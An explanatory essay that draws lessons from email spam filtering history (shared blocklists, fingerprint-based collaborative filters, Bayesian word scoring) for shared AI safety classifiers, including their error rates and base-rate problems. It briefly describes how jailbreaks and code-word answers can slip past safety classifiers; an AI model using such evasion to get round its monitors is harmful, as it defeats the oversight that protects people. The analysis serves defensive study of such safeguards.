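# What the history of email spam filtering suggests for shared AI safety classifiers

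## What are spam filters and AI safety classifiers, and what can be shared?

Email spam filtering is the automatic sorting of incoming mail to keep unwanted bulk messages out of inboxes. Mail operators have done this since the 1990s, usually with others. They consult shared lists of abusive senders, pool their users' spam reports, and often leave all the filtering to an outside company. Companies that run AI models now do something that looks similar with safety classifiers, which are usually smaller models that check users' requests and the main model's answers for material the company wants to block or review. Some of these companies have started to share attack reports, methods and, in a few cases, the classifiers themselves with one another.

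People already compare AI safety classifiers to spam filters. In August 2025 the news site Axios, in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, wrote that a new classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons "acts similarly to a spam filter". Anthropic, which built it for its Claude models, made the same comparison in its announcement and planned to offer its approach to other AI companies. Email operators have almost thirty years' experience of relying on each other's lists and filters and a long record of what went wrong, while AI companies have very little of either.

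### The mail server's decision

Spam has no universally accepted definition. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a standard review of the field, defines it as "unwanted communication intended to be delivered to an indiscriminate target" despite measures to prevent its delivery. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of abusive senders, defines it as "unsolicited bulk email" and considers whether the recipient gave permission, not what the message contains. Many large mailbox companies treat as spam whatever their users complain about, according to an article at CircleID, an internet-industry site. A newsletter that someone signed up for and then got tired of is therefore legitimate by the Spamhaus definition but may well be spam by the mailbox companies' definition. Cormack estimates that people substantially disagree about perhaps 3% of messages.

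When one mail server offers a message to another, the receiving server can accept or reject it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets the rules for this exchange, and its *SMTP* (2025) is a draft revision of them. If the receiving server accepts the message, it returns the code 250 and becomes responsible for delivering the message or passing it on. If it rejects the message, it returns the code 550 while the two servers are still connected, so the sending server gets an error. An operator can also accept a message and then file it in a spam or quarantine folder, which people check irregularly or never. An operator can even accept a message and silently discard it, but the draft calls this "extremely dangerous" because senders expect mail either to arrive or to come back.

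Under the same draft, a server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to its operator. The draft also warns that sites that overuse this right would threaten email's near-universal reach.

Broadly, a filter can use evidence about who is sending a message and what the message contains. Evidence about the sender includes the address of the connecting machine and the history of the sending domain. It can come from a blocklist, a published list of addresses or domains judged abusive, which a server can query before accepting the message. Evidence about the content includes words, links and attachments. Cormack divides the evidence slightly differently, into the message itself and everything outside it, such as the filter's memory of earlier mail, corrections from users, and reports from other servers. Cormack's division is more useful for thinking about sharing,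 since most of what lies outside the message can come from another organisation.

The filter turns this evidence into a score and flags the message as spam if the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Cormack writes this condition as *c(m) > t*, where *c(m)* is the score of message *m* and *t* is the threshold.

### What an AI safety classifier does

Like a spam filter, a safety classifier produces a score and compares it with a threshold. Their underlying software also overlaps. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) describes a large language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocks 20% more spam in Gmail than before.

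The classifier can check what goes into the main model, what comes out, or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The input classifier scores the request. As the answer appears on the user's screen, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or a piece of one) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a single classifier that replaced the pair. It reads the answer together with the request, because an answer in agreed code words can look harmless by itself.

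The score measures whichever harms the provider has in mind. A provider is any organisation that runs a service and must decide what to let through, whether a mail operator or an AI company. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, trained OpenAI's early moderation model to score sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the worst forms of the first three. Sharma and colleagues instead wrote rules about weapons. Their example rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and restrict purifying certain chemicals.

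A classifier for such rules is usually trained on thousands of examples that people or other models have labeled according to the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative, a model that takes the written policy as input along with the text it judges. Developers can then change the policy by editing a document, without retraining the model. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

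A flagged request isn't always refused. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and passes many of the flagged requests to a less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic can also add instructions that steer the answer, for instance when someone appears to be asking for help with malware. A flag can also trigger a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues tested such a system on a month of real traffic. Its first check needs very little computation because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed. That check sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation, and the two together would have refused 0.05% of exchanges.

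### Two kinds of error and a base-rate problem

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks something legitimate, and a false negative when it lets abuse through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a false positive from Fable 5's first days, when the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another safety classifier, reports false positives on harmless prompts with figurative phrases such as "burn it down". For some of its other false positives, the benchmark's label is debatable, much as people disagree about what counts as spam.

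The two error rates have different denominators:

- false positive rate = legitimate items flagged ÷ all legitimate items
- false negative rate = abusive items missed ÷ all abusive items

Detection, or the catch rate, is one minus the false negative rate. For a given filter, lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more legitimate traffic, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better filter or better evidence reduces both kinds of error at once. A provider may start by deciding how many wrongful blocks it will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, then measured how many attacks got through.

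How many wrongful blocks are tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In email, Cormack regards losing a legitimate message as generally worse than receiving a spam, with viruses and phishing as possible exceptions. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010), a test of commercial filters, also gave more weight to wrongful blocks. A filter passed if its catch rate minus three times its false positive rate was at least 96. One that caught 99% of spam and blocked 1% of legitimate mail would have scored exactly 96.

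For biology, Anthropic instead preferred blocking harmless requests to missing dangerous ones. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that much of the field is dual use, meaning the same request may help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewritten rules and a retrained classifier later cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. For cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic adopted a stricter classifier and acknowledged that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

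When abuse is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. It will flag 95 harmful requests and about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 420 will be right.

The two rates are realistic. Sharma and colleagues report that their improved system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, and that it raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Treating that rise as a false positive rate is a simplification, but a mild one if nearly all real traffic is harmless. The figure of 100 harmful requests is an assumption, and it matters more than anything else in the calculation. Here is the same classifier with other proportions of harmful requests:

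| Harmful requests in 10 million | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (assumed) | 95 | about 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 4,000 (0.04%) | 3,800 | about 40,000 | 9% |
| 800,000 (8%) | 760,000 | about 37,000 | 95% |

The middle row uses the share of prompts involving self-harm that Markov and colleagues found in a sample of OpenAI's traffic. The last row uses an estimate from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety monitors, that roughly 8% of real queries are malicious in a broad sense. A provider that screens for anything objectionable can therefore mostly trust its flags, but one that screens for requests for help with chemical weapons cannot, even if its classifier is equally accurate. The share of unwanted messages in email is at least as high as the share in the last row, since unwanted bulk mail vastly outnumbers wanted mail.

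Reducing false positives helps a great deal. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, the 40,000 false flags would fall to about 5,000, and if detection stayed at 95%, one flag in 54 would be correct. But rates this low are hard to verify before launch. Anthropic's nuclear classifier produced no false positives in a test that used a little over 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Even if all of those prompts were harmless, a classifier with a true false positive rate of about 1% could get the same result, and that rate would produce 100,000 false flags in 10 million requests. On real traffic, Anthropic's classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

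### Four degrees of sharing

Any provider that filters must decide what counts as abuse, how to recognise it, where to set the threshold, and what to do with flagged items. Providers can share the means of filtering to very different degrees, and the more they share, the fewer of these decisions each provider makes for itself.

| What providers share | In email | In AI | What each provider still decides |
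|---|---|---|---|
| **Indicators**: lists of known abuse | Spamhaus's lists of addresses and domains | Databases of codes for known child abuse images, which Anthropic compares with uploads | How much a match counts, what other evidence to use, the threshold, the action |
| **Data**: labelled examples | Research collections of mail sorted into spam and legitimate | The labelled texts that Markov and colleagues released | Which examples to keep or relabel, what classifier to train, the threshold, the action |
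| **Model**: a classifier that each provider runs itself | SpamAssassin, a free filter that operators install on their own servers | OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | The threshold or settings, the action, when to update |
| **Service**: one operator's classifier for everyone | Google's filter for organisations that use its Workspace mail | OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, which developers query over the internet | Whether to use the service, and whatever else its operator leaves open |

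Whatever providers share usually includes a definition of abuse. A list applies its compiler's view only to the addresses on it, while a classifier trained on labelled data extends the labeller's view to new cases. Markov and colleagues label "I will kill you" as violence, for example, but note that the sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. A provider of a story-writing tool would have to relabel such examples or accept that its classifier may flag harmless stories. A finished model's definition is normally fixed in its parameters, but with gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI publishes the parameters and each developer writes the policy. The operator of a shared service can also change the classifier for all its customers on the same day.

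A provider does not always make the decisions it could make, though. A mail operator that sets its server to reject every message from a listed address is only using shared indicators, and in principle it keeps every decision in the last column of the table. In practice, the list's compiler decides which addresses are blocked. By contrast, a developer who sends text to the Moderation endpoint gets back scores, and can still ignore them, apply a stricter threshold, or have a person review the text.

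## How do shared email blocklists work, and how did so many servers come to rely on one?

The first blocklist to spread widely began as a private one. In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started listing the IP addresses of machines that had sent them spam or done other things they objected to. An IP address is the number that other computers use to reach a machine, such as 192.0.2.99. Other network managers soon wanted the list, as Levine recounts in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010), a technical description of how such lists work. Rand and Vixie first sent it out as a routing feed, which routers load automatically, and routers that used it dropped all traffic from the listed addresses. The list became known as the Real-time Blackhole List, or RBL.

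The feed also gave Vixie some legal protection. According to *BGP blackholing spam* (Vixie, 1997), he had taken an earlier list off his website after legal threats, and now distributed entries only in a form that let him revoke any of them immediately.

Many mail operators wanted to refuse spam without blocking all other traffic from the same network. On 3 October 1997 Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie, converted the feed into entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for looking up names. He then wrote a four-line rule that made the company's mail server look up each sender and refuse mail from those listed, without blocking their other traffic. Levine credits Rand and Vixie with this step, but Vixie (2008) credits Ziegast in *History Question* and admits he had not known that the mail software could do it. The DNS version soon overtook the routing feed. Other people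 started DNS lists, some to compete with the RBL and some to cover other kinds of addresses.

### The decline of MAPS and the rise of Spamhaus

Vixie and a team of volunteers ran the RBL as the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). They used it to stop spam and to make networks change their behaviour. In June 1998 they listed mail servers of Microsoft's MSN service, which were open relays, meaning they forwarded mail for anyone, including spammers. According to *RBL Update* (Vixie, 1998), MSN moved its relays to new addresses and told a customer that only the people doing the blocking could fix the problem. After three and a half days Microsoft gave in and promised to close the relays, and MAPS removed the listing.

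Running the blocklist was expensive. In September 1997 the network engineer Randy Bush wrote that he could not guess what resources the effort would take, mainly because someone had to maintain the list (his message started the exchange in which Vixie explained the routing feed). *Affects of the balkanization of mail blacklisting* (Arbon, 2001) reports that MAPS had spent several million dollars by 2001, 99% of it from Rand and Vixie personally. Margie Arbon, a manager at MAPS, complained that some internet providers sent it tens of millions of free queries a day and would not pay for a subscription. MAPS ended free access on 31 July 2001, explaining in its notice that the free servers worked so well that providers had no reason to pay. For most mid-sized networks the new fee was about five cents per user per year.

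The fee was small, but it changed how people saw the list. Anders Andersson, at Uppsala University, had reported more than 200 open relays to MAPS as a contribution to a common good. In *MAPS disabling free access*, Andersson (2001) objected to having to pay to see those entries again and expected to contribute less in future. Al Iverson, a former MAPS employee, pointed out on the blog Spam Resource that if fewer networks used the RBL, a listing would hurt spammers' hosts less and give them less reason to reform. A shared AI classifier could have both problems if it relied on attack reports from companies that later had to pay for it.

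MAPS had also lost its main rival. The Register's *MAPS to start charging for anti-spam list* (2001) reports that ORBS, another list of open relays, had closed that year after a court case, and that none of three attempts to revive it had become as popular. The Register presumed MAPS was taking advantage of this, while Arbon maintained that the fees only covered costs. The RBL eventually became a commercial service of the security company Trend Micro. Vixie (2009), in *Global Blackhole Service*, regretted not keeping it noncommercial, but wrote that "lawyers are expensive, and volunteers burn out faster than employees".

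Spamhaus took over much of the role that MAPS had played. Steve Linford founded it in London in 1998 as a non-profit company, and it launched its first blocklist in 2001, the year MAPS started charging. Spamhaus' *Protecting users since 1998* gives the dates of its later lists, and Spamhaus' *Available Zones* gives the code with which each one answers a query:

| List | Since | What it contains | Answer code |
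|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | 2001 | Addresses that its investigators have linked to spam | 127.0.0.2 |
| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | 2004 | Machines that show signs of malware or outside control | 127.0.0.4 |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | 2007 | Addresses that should not send mail directly, such as home connections | 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 |
| Combined Spam Sources (CSS) | 2009 | Addresses that an automatic system has seen sending spam | 127.0.0.3 |

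In 2010 Spamhaus added a list of domains, which servers query by name.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message to a server that uses ZEN, the Spamhaus list that combines the four above.

1. The machine connects, and the receiving server notes its address before it accepts the text of the message.
2. The server reverses the four parts of the address, which gives 99.2.0.192. It does this because an IP address starts with its most general part, while a DNS name ends with it.
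3. The server appends the list's zone, which is the domain name under which the list is published. It then asks the DNS for 99.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org.
4. If the address is not on the list, the DNS answers that no such name exists. If it is, the answer is a code such as 127.0.0.4. A second record can give the reason in words.
5. The server rejects the message with a 550 error, which often names the list, or it carries on with delivery.

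The codes look like IP addresses because the DNS was built to return those. They start with 127 because such addresses lead a computer back to itself, so software that mistakes a code for a real address does no harm to anyone else. Vixie tells of a customer who looked up a company's mail server by hand and skipped the second step, reversing the address. The address ended in 2, so the query matched an entry for unassigned addresses that started with 2. The customer concluded that the company was a spammer and cancelled a leased line.

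According to Levine, servers commonly check several lists in turn and reject mail at the first match, but they can also give each list a weight and add up a score, so that one listing need not be enough to reject a message. Rejecting mail during the connection avoids a problem described in Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, in which a filter accepts spam, later tries to return it, and often sends it to an innocent person whose address the spammer forged.

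The answer codes let an operator treat different kinds of listing differently. An address on the PBL, for instance, may never have sent any spam. But Levine writes that mail servers most often treat any answer as a listing. Those servers ignore the distinction and can also mistake error messages for listings. In 2021, as its *Using our public mirrors?* explains, Spamhaus began to introduce error codes for a misspelled zone or too many queries. A server that reads those codes as listings will reject mail from senders who are not on any list.

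Servers query the list for most incoming messages, so its operator can also use the query logs to estimate how much mail an address is sending. Levine notes that a few operators have done so.

### How an address gets on a list and off again

In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied 29 blocklist operators through their websites, public reports and experiments, and found that the operators get their evidence from three main sources.

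Blocklist operators get their most important evidence from spamtraps, which are email addresses that no real person uses and whose mail goes to the operator. Some never had an owner, while others had one but have lapsed. Operators leave them where spammers collect addresses, such as in the source code of web pages. Nobody can have asked for mail at an address that never had an owner, so operators treat a message to a trap as strong evidence of spam.

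But ordinary people write to traps too. Some Spamhaus traps are at domains like gmail.com.com, which are easy to type by mistake. Over 15 months, customers of Coremail, a large Chinese email company, sent 64,785 messages to Spamhaus traps, and the most common addresses were typing errors. On 6 February 2023 they sent 1,690. That day, other servers rejected 476,108 messages from Coremail because its servers were on Spamhaus's lists, compared with 18,847 on an average day. Li and colleagues also showed that an attacker can use traps to get an innocent server listed.

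The second source is relay servers. Two operators, Uceprotect and Junkemailfilter, filter mail for other organisations. Their customers' incoming mail passes through the operator's servers, so the operator sees who is sending spam. The third source is data from partners, such as the mail logs of cloud companies. Spamhaus also employs investigators, and network owners themselves submit many of the PBL's entries.

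Each list operator then applies its own rules about how much evidence is enough for a listing. Levine deliberately left such rules out of the description of the lookup. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) reports on a later document, under which operators should publish their criteria for listing and removal and answer removal requests quickly. More than a decade later, Li and colleagues still found many operators opaque. Some secrecy is necessary, since a trap is useless once spammers know about it. But secrecy also often prevents mail operators who adopt a list from knowing exactly what a listing means.

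Blocklists can add an address within minutes. When Li and colleagues got their own test servers listed, Spamhaus took less than three minutes and the slowest lists took a day. Removal takes longer. Most lists automatically drop an address if the abuse stops. In these tests, removal took seven days at Spamhaus and between three and 30 days across the lists. Most operators also accept requests for earlier removal, typically with proof that the applicant controls the address and an explanation of what happened. A few charge a fee, and some keep repeat offenders listed for longer.

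### Does the list advise or decide?

Defenders of blocklists stressed that a list cannot block anything by itself. Iverson wrote that MAPS had no way to get between two networks, and that anybody who used the RBL "specifically chooses to do so". The law professor David Post built a political argument on this in *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000). He described the RBL as a group boycott that each network was free to join, and thought that many such uncoordinated choices were a good way to make internet policy. Post was answering Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, who had called the people behind such lists "vigilantes" and wanted a forum where people could dissent and decide such questions together.

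Post is right that operators have a choice, and some have used it. In the 1997 exchange with Vixie, one network operator described using the earlier published list but making exceptions by hand. For example, the operator would not block a nearby internet provider on the list, because its customers probably exchanged mail with the operator's own. The operator also worried that an automatic feed would leave no chance to review entries before they took effect.

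Iverson, who supported blocklists, conceded that providers followed MAPS "often without review of individual listings". When MAPS listed a large network, some subscribers wrote to ask whether Vixie was crazy, so they evidently learned of the decision only after their servers had begun to enforce it. Some never looked at their settings again. In 2009, long after free access had ended, the original RBL address was still getting more than 100 queries a second. Spamhaus itself advises administrators to understand any list fully before they use it, and Levine warns that they are letting whoever runs the list manage part of their servers.

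Li and colleagues tested how heavily large mail companies rely on Spamhaus. They opened accounts at 15 popular services, checked that mail from their test server arrived, and then got the server's address listed. Seven of the 15 rejected more than 99% of its mail from then on. They had no other reason to reject it, so the listing alone was almost always enough. The other eight rejected a smaller share, which suggests that a large company can do without the list or treat it as one signal among several. Smaller companies may have less choice. Li and colleagues argue that most email companies lack the resources to build their own blocklists.

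Post's argument has two further problems. First, the administrator chooses whether to use the list, but is usually not the person waiting for the mail. In Post's own example, a university that followed the RBL would delete a professor's messages to and from a listed provider, whatever the professor thought of the list. Second, MAPS wanted to do more than advise. It could make Microsoft close its relays only because many networks followed the list at once, and Iverson worried about losing this power.

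### How many servers use blocklists

To find out who uses blocklists, Li and colleagues studied bounce messages, the error reports that come back when a server rejects mail. These reports often include the name of the list responsible. Coremail gave the researchers 190 million bounce messages from June 2022 to September 2023, and they searched these for the names of 60 list operators. They ruled out sending mail from listed addresses to a great many servers and counting the rejections, because that would itself have meant sending unwanted bulk mail.

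Bounce messages from 307,244 recipient domains named a blocklist. Of these domains, 288,514 (94%) relied on Spamhaus. (The paper gives 90%, apparently because it divides by the number of domain-list pairs, which counts domains that use several lists more than once.) SpamCop came second with 15,825 domains. About 95% of the domains used only one list, and fewer than 0.4% used more than five.

Busy domains were much more likely to turn up:

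| Recipient domains, ranked by mail received from Coremail | Share found to use a blocklist |
|---|---|
| Top 100 | 53% |
| Top 1,000 | 45% |
| Top 10,000 | 46% |
| All 3.35 million | about 9% |

All 53 of the domains in the top row used Spamhaus.

These shares are lower bounds. Some servers reject mail because of a blocklist without naming it, and one error message says only "Listed in Many RBLs". A server that uses a list to calculate a score, or to move mail to the spam folder, may produce no bounce. And a domain can show up only if a Coremail customer wrote to it from an address that was on the domain's chosen list at the time. A small domain that received a handful of messages from Coremail had few chances to return a bounce that named a blocklist, so the 9% in the last row probably reflects the method more than how many small domains use one.

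The same limits make the other figures less certain. If a server checks three lists in turn and stops at the first match, its bounces may show only one of them, so fewer than 95% of the domains may depend on a single list. Spamhaus's share could also be too high if Coremail's servers were on Spamhaus's lists more often than on others. But only a very large bias could produce its eighteenfold lead over SpamCop.

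### Why so many chose Spamhaus

Price is one likely reason so many servers came to rely on Spamhaus. Operators, including the one Arbon was replying to, had wanted a free list that everyone could share. Spamhaus offered free lookups just as MAPS withdrew them, and it found a way to pay for them. Its lists are free within a fair-use policy, while a partner company, Spamhaus Technology, sells to users who need real-time delivery at high volume. MAPS had tried something similar, but its heaviest users stayed on the free service. Spamhaus now makes that harder by answering excessive queries with an error code.

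Convenience probably helped too. Since January 2007, when Spamhaus launched ZEN (Spamhaus, 2008), one query has covered several kinds of abuse, so administrators have less reason to add a second list. More than 20 open-source mail server programs have blocklist lookups built in, so they only have to enter a zone name.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Spamhaus claims that its lists reject very little legitimate mail. Li and colleagues tracked 50,987 outgoing mail servers of popular domains for two months and found 77% of them on at least one blocklist at some point, but only 17% on Spamhaus's. An operator who rejected mail from every server on any list would have blocked most of these servers at some point. Still, 17% is a large share of major mail servers, and the 77% figure combines all the lists. Some of the listings may also have been correct, since spammers use the big services too.

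Finally, many organisations never chose a blocklist, because another company runs their mail. Of the 307,244 domains, 185,996 (61%) had their mail at outlook.com, Microsoft's hosting service. The next largest host, Mimecast, had 4%. Hosted domains presumably get whatever lists their host uses, and Microsoft's rejection messages name Spamhaus, so one company's decision may account for well over half of Spamhaus's apparent users. That would not explain Spamhaus's whole lead, because even if every domain at outlook.com used it, at least 102,518 of the other 121,248 domains (85%) did too.

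## How do spam filters learn from the reports of many users?

When a user reports a message as spam, a collaborative filter helps block the same or similar messages for everyone else who takes part. Because the filter checks the message rather than its source, it can catch spam from a server that also carries wanted mail, where a blocklist of sending machines is of little help.

The programmer Vipul Ved Prakash built Vipul's Razor, an early collaborative filter, after a short time on Usenet discussion groups left him flooded with spam (interview in Haskins 2005, *ISPadmin*). Pyzor and the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) work similarly. Frank Tobin wrote Pyzor partly because Razor's server software was not open source, according to Pyzor's *About* page. Vernon Schryver developed the DCC from an idea of Paul Vixie, co-founder of the RBL.

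### From message to fingerprint

Participants can share spam reports without showing each other their mail. Each computes a fingerprint of a message, which is a short code that stands for it, and asks a server how often others have reported the same code.

The obvious way to make a fingerprint is to put the whole message through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. But changing a single character of the text gives a completely different code. Headers differ from one copy of a spam to the next, and spammers insert random text to make each copy unique. Pyzor therefore throws most of the message away first:

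1. It discards the headers.
2. If the message has more than four lines, it keeps three lines from about a fifth of the way down and three more from further on.
3. It removes email addresses, web addresses, HTML tags, spaces, and any word of ten or more characters.
4. It discards lines shorter than eight characters.
5. It hashes what is left.

Two copies of a long message that differ only in the greeting and a tracking link will get the same fingerprint. But Tony M. (2009), then a new Pyzor developer, pointed out on the project's mailing list that a spammer can change the fingerprint just by inserting a line break in the right place. He also thought six lines were too few to identify a message, so unrelated messages could share a fingerprint and cause false positives. A message with only one short phrase and a link has nothing left to hash.

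Other systems use several fingerprints, so a change that defeats one may not defeat the rest. DCC computes an exact code for the message body and two "fuzzy" codes, which ignore details that tend to vary between copies. Schryver has revised the fuzzy codes several times as spam has changed. The second version of Vipul's Razor includes Nilsimsa, a method that gives similar texts similar codes. Razor also hashes a section of the message chosen by a random number that changes regularly, so spammers don't know which part to alter.

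Another method, I-Match, compares the message with a fixed list of words and hashes only the words that appear in both. Adding random words that are not on the list therefore does not change the hash. Repeating the process with slightly different lists makes the method harder to defeat.

Cloudmark, which Prakash co-founded in 2001, sold filters that used the same reports as Razor but more kinds of fingerprint. Prakash put Razor's accuracy at about 90% and that of Cloudmark's products at 98% or more, which gives a rough idea of how much better fingerprints can improve accuracy. These are a vendor's own figures, and he did not say how he measured accuracy.

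Fingerprints work well against spam because a campaign sends nearly the same text to many people. They could work equally well against a jailbreak that people copy from one another, but they would do little against a harmful request that someone writes in their own words.

### What the servers count

A mail server sends DCC the codes for a message and gets back the total number of recipients for each code, according to DCC's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*. If a total exceeds the server operator's threshold, the message is bulk mail. It may still be a newsletter that people signed up for, so each operator has to keep a list of the bulk senders its users want to hear from.

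Pyzor's *Introduction* explains that participants can look up a message's fingerprint and report it as spam or as legitimate. Pyzor counts both kinds of report, and the operator decides how to weigh them. Stalwart's *Collaborative digests*, part of the manual for a mail server program, describes one way to do this. By default, Stalwart marks a message if its fingerprint has more than five spam reports, unless it also has at least ten legitimate reports and these amount to at least a fifth of the spam reports. Stalwart would therefore mark a message whose fingerprint has 100 spam reports and 15 legitimate ones, but not one with 50 and 15. The mark adds only 3.5 points to the message's spam score, so other evidence can still outweigh it.

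The two designs also differ in what participants contribute. Every DCC lookup is also a report, so nobody can use the counts without adding to them. Stalwart queries Pyzor but never reports to it, so servers that run Stalwart benefit from other people's reports without contributing any. They still reveal a fingerprint of every checked message to Pyzor's operator.

### Which reporters to believe

Counting every report equally is unreliable because people make mistakes and some lie. In the first version of Razor, bad reports occasionally caused the filter to block legitimate bulk mail. The second version requires reporters to register and weights their reports by how much they have agreed with others in the past.

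In the system Prakash described to Haskins, each fingerprint has a confidence value from −100 (legitimate) to 100 (spam). The value depends on how many trusted reporters have reported the fingerprint and how much trust each of them has. When the trusted reporters broadly agree about a fingerprint, the system awards a trust point to a few of those who took part and deducts points from some who disagreed. The first trusted reporters were Prakash, some early users and Cloudmark staff. New users became trusted by agreeing with them, and then helped to select the next ones.

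Cloudmark kept many of the details secret. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, published a complete system of the same kind and tested it on reports from a large email provider. Each user has a trust score *T* between 0 and 1, which changes as follows:

- after an award: new *T* = *T* + *α*(1 − *T*)
- after a penalty: new *T* = *T* − *βT*

In the main tests, *α* was 0.3 and *β* was 0.5. A new user's trust score starts at 0 and rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 with three awards. One penalty then cuts it to 0.33, about where it was after the first award. The system counts a user's reports only if their trust score is above a minimum, which was 0.3 in these tests. For each message, it adds up the trust scores of everyone above the minimum who has reported the message's fingerprint, and it blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold.

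In these tests, the award went to the first person to report a message that the community then judged to be spam, and the penalty went to anyone who marked such a message as legitimate. Wrongly reporting a wanted message as spam carried no direct penalty, so the scheme discouraged letting spam through more than it discouraged overblocking. Users also sent about 1.5 million "this is spam" reports a day but only 30,000 reports that a message was legitimate, probably in part because they have to look in the spam folder to find a wrongly blocked message.

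Trusted users sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the spam, compared with 83.5% for other users. However, a group of 34,803 trusted users reported only 43.8% of the known spam fingerprints that had got past the provider's existing filter. That figure assumes that one trusted report is enough to block a message, and coverage dropped sharply when the system required more. At the researchers' usual threshold, 0.2% of the number of trusted users, a group of this size would need about 70 fully trusted reports to block a message. The researchers could not measure false positives because nobody had labelled the legitimate messages.

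Trust scores of this kind measure agreement, which is not always the same as being right. When a newsletter divides opinion, people who want it can lose trust for saying so. (Attackers can also earn trust in order to abuse it later.)

An AI provider would have trouble getting similar help from its users. People who receive spam usually want it stopped, but a user who gets a harmful answer past a safety classifier usually wanted that answer and has no reason to report it. The users most likely to complain are those whose harmless requests the classifier blocked. Reports of missed abuse would have to come mainly from the provider's reviewers and researchers who test its safeguards.

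### Learning which words signal spam

A fingerprint cannot help the first people to receive a new message. A learned filter can, because it looks for features that the message shares with earlier spam. Researchers published such filters in 1998, but the idea became popular with an essay by the programmer Paul Graham. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in each collection. The spam score of a word *w* is

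*p(w)* = *b(w)* ÷ (*b(w)* + 2*g(w)*)

where *b(w)* is the number of times the word occurs in the spam collection divided by the number of spam messages, and *g(w)* is the same for legitimate mail. Graham doubled *g(w)* to reduce false positives. He kept all scores between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave 0.4 to words that the filter had not seen before. The filter picks the 15 words in a new message whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

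*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ ÷ (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ))

If *P* is above 0.9, the message counts as spam.

Suppose a programmer has sorted 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and receives the message "Order free Lisp book" (Lisp is a programming language). The counts below are invented, with no word occurring twice in the same training message. The last column shows the scores from SpamBayes, a later filter.

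| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Graham's score | SpamBayes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order | 300 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| free | 400 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Lisp | 0 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| book | 120 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

For "order", *b(w)* is 0.3 and *g(w)* is 0.05, so Graham's score is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The product of the four scores is 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0036. Subtracting each score from 1 and multiplying the results gives 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.0198. So *P* = 0.0036 ÷ (0.0036 + 0.0198), or about 0.15, and the filter delivers the message.

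Suppose a colleague has the same counts, except that none of their mail mentions Lisp. Their filter gives that word a spam probability of 0.4 instead of 0.01, so *P* rises to 0.92 and the same message goes to the spam folder.

Graham's formula wrongly treats words as independent evidence. A message that contains "sex" is more likely to also contain "porn", so the filter can count the same clue several times. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* explains that the project's developers started with this formula and found that it gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, even when that score was wrong.

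They adopted a different method from Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. It leaves out Graham's doubling and pulls the scores of rare words towards the middle:

*f(w)* = (*sx* + *np(w)*) ÷ (*s* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is the assumed score of an unknown word, and *s* is the weight given to that assumption. With Robinson's suggested values, *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, a word that has appeared in one spam message and no other messages scores 0.75 instead of 1.

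The filter then computes separate scores for the evidence that the message is spam (*S*) and the evidence that it is legitimate (*H*):

- *S* = *F*(−2 × the sum of ln(1 − *f(w)*))
- *H* = *F*(−2 × the sum of ln *f(w)*)
- final score = (1 + *S* − *H*) ÷ 2

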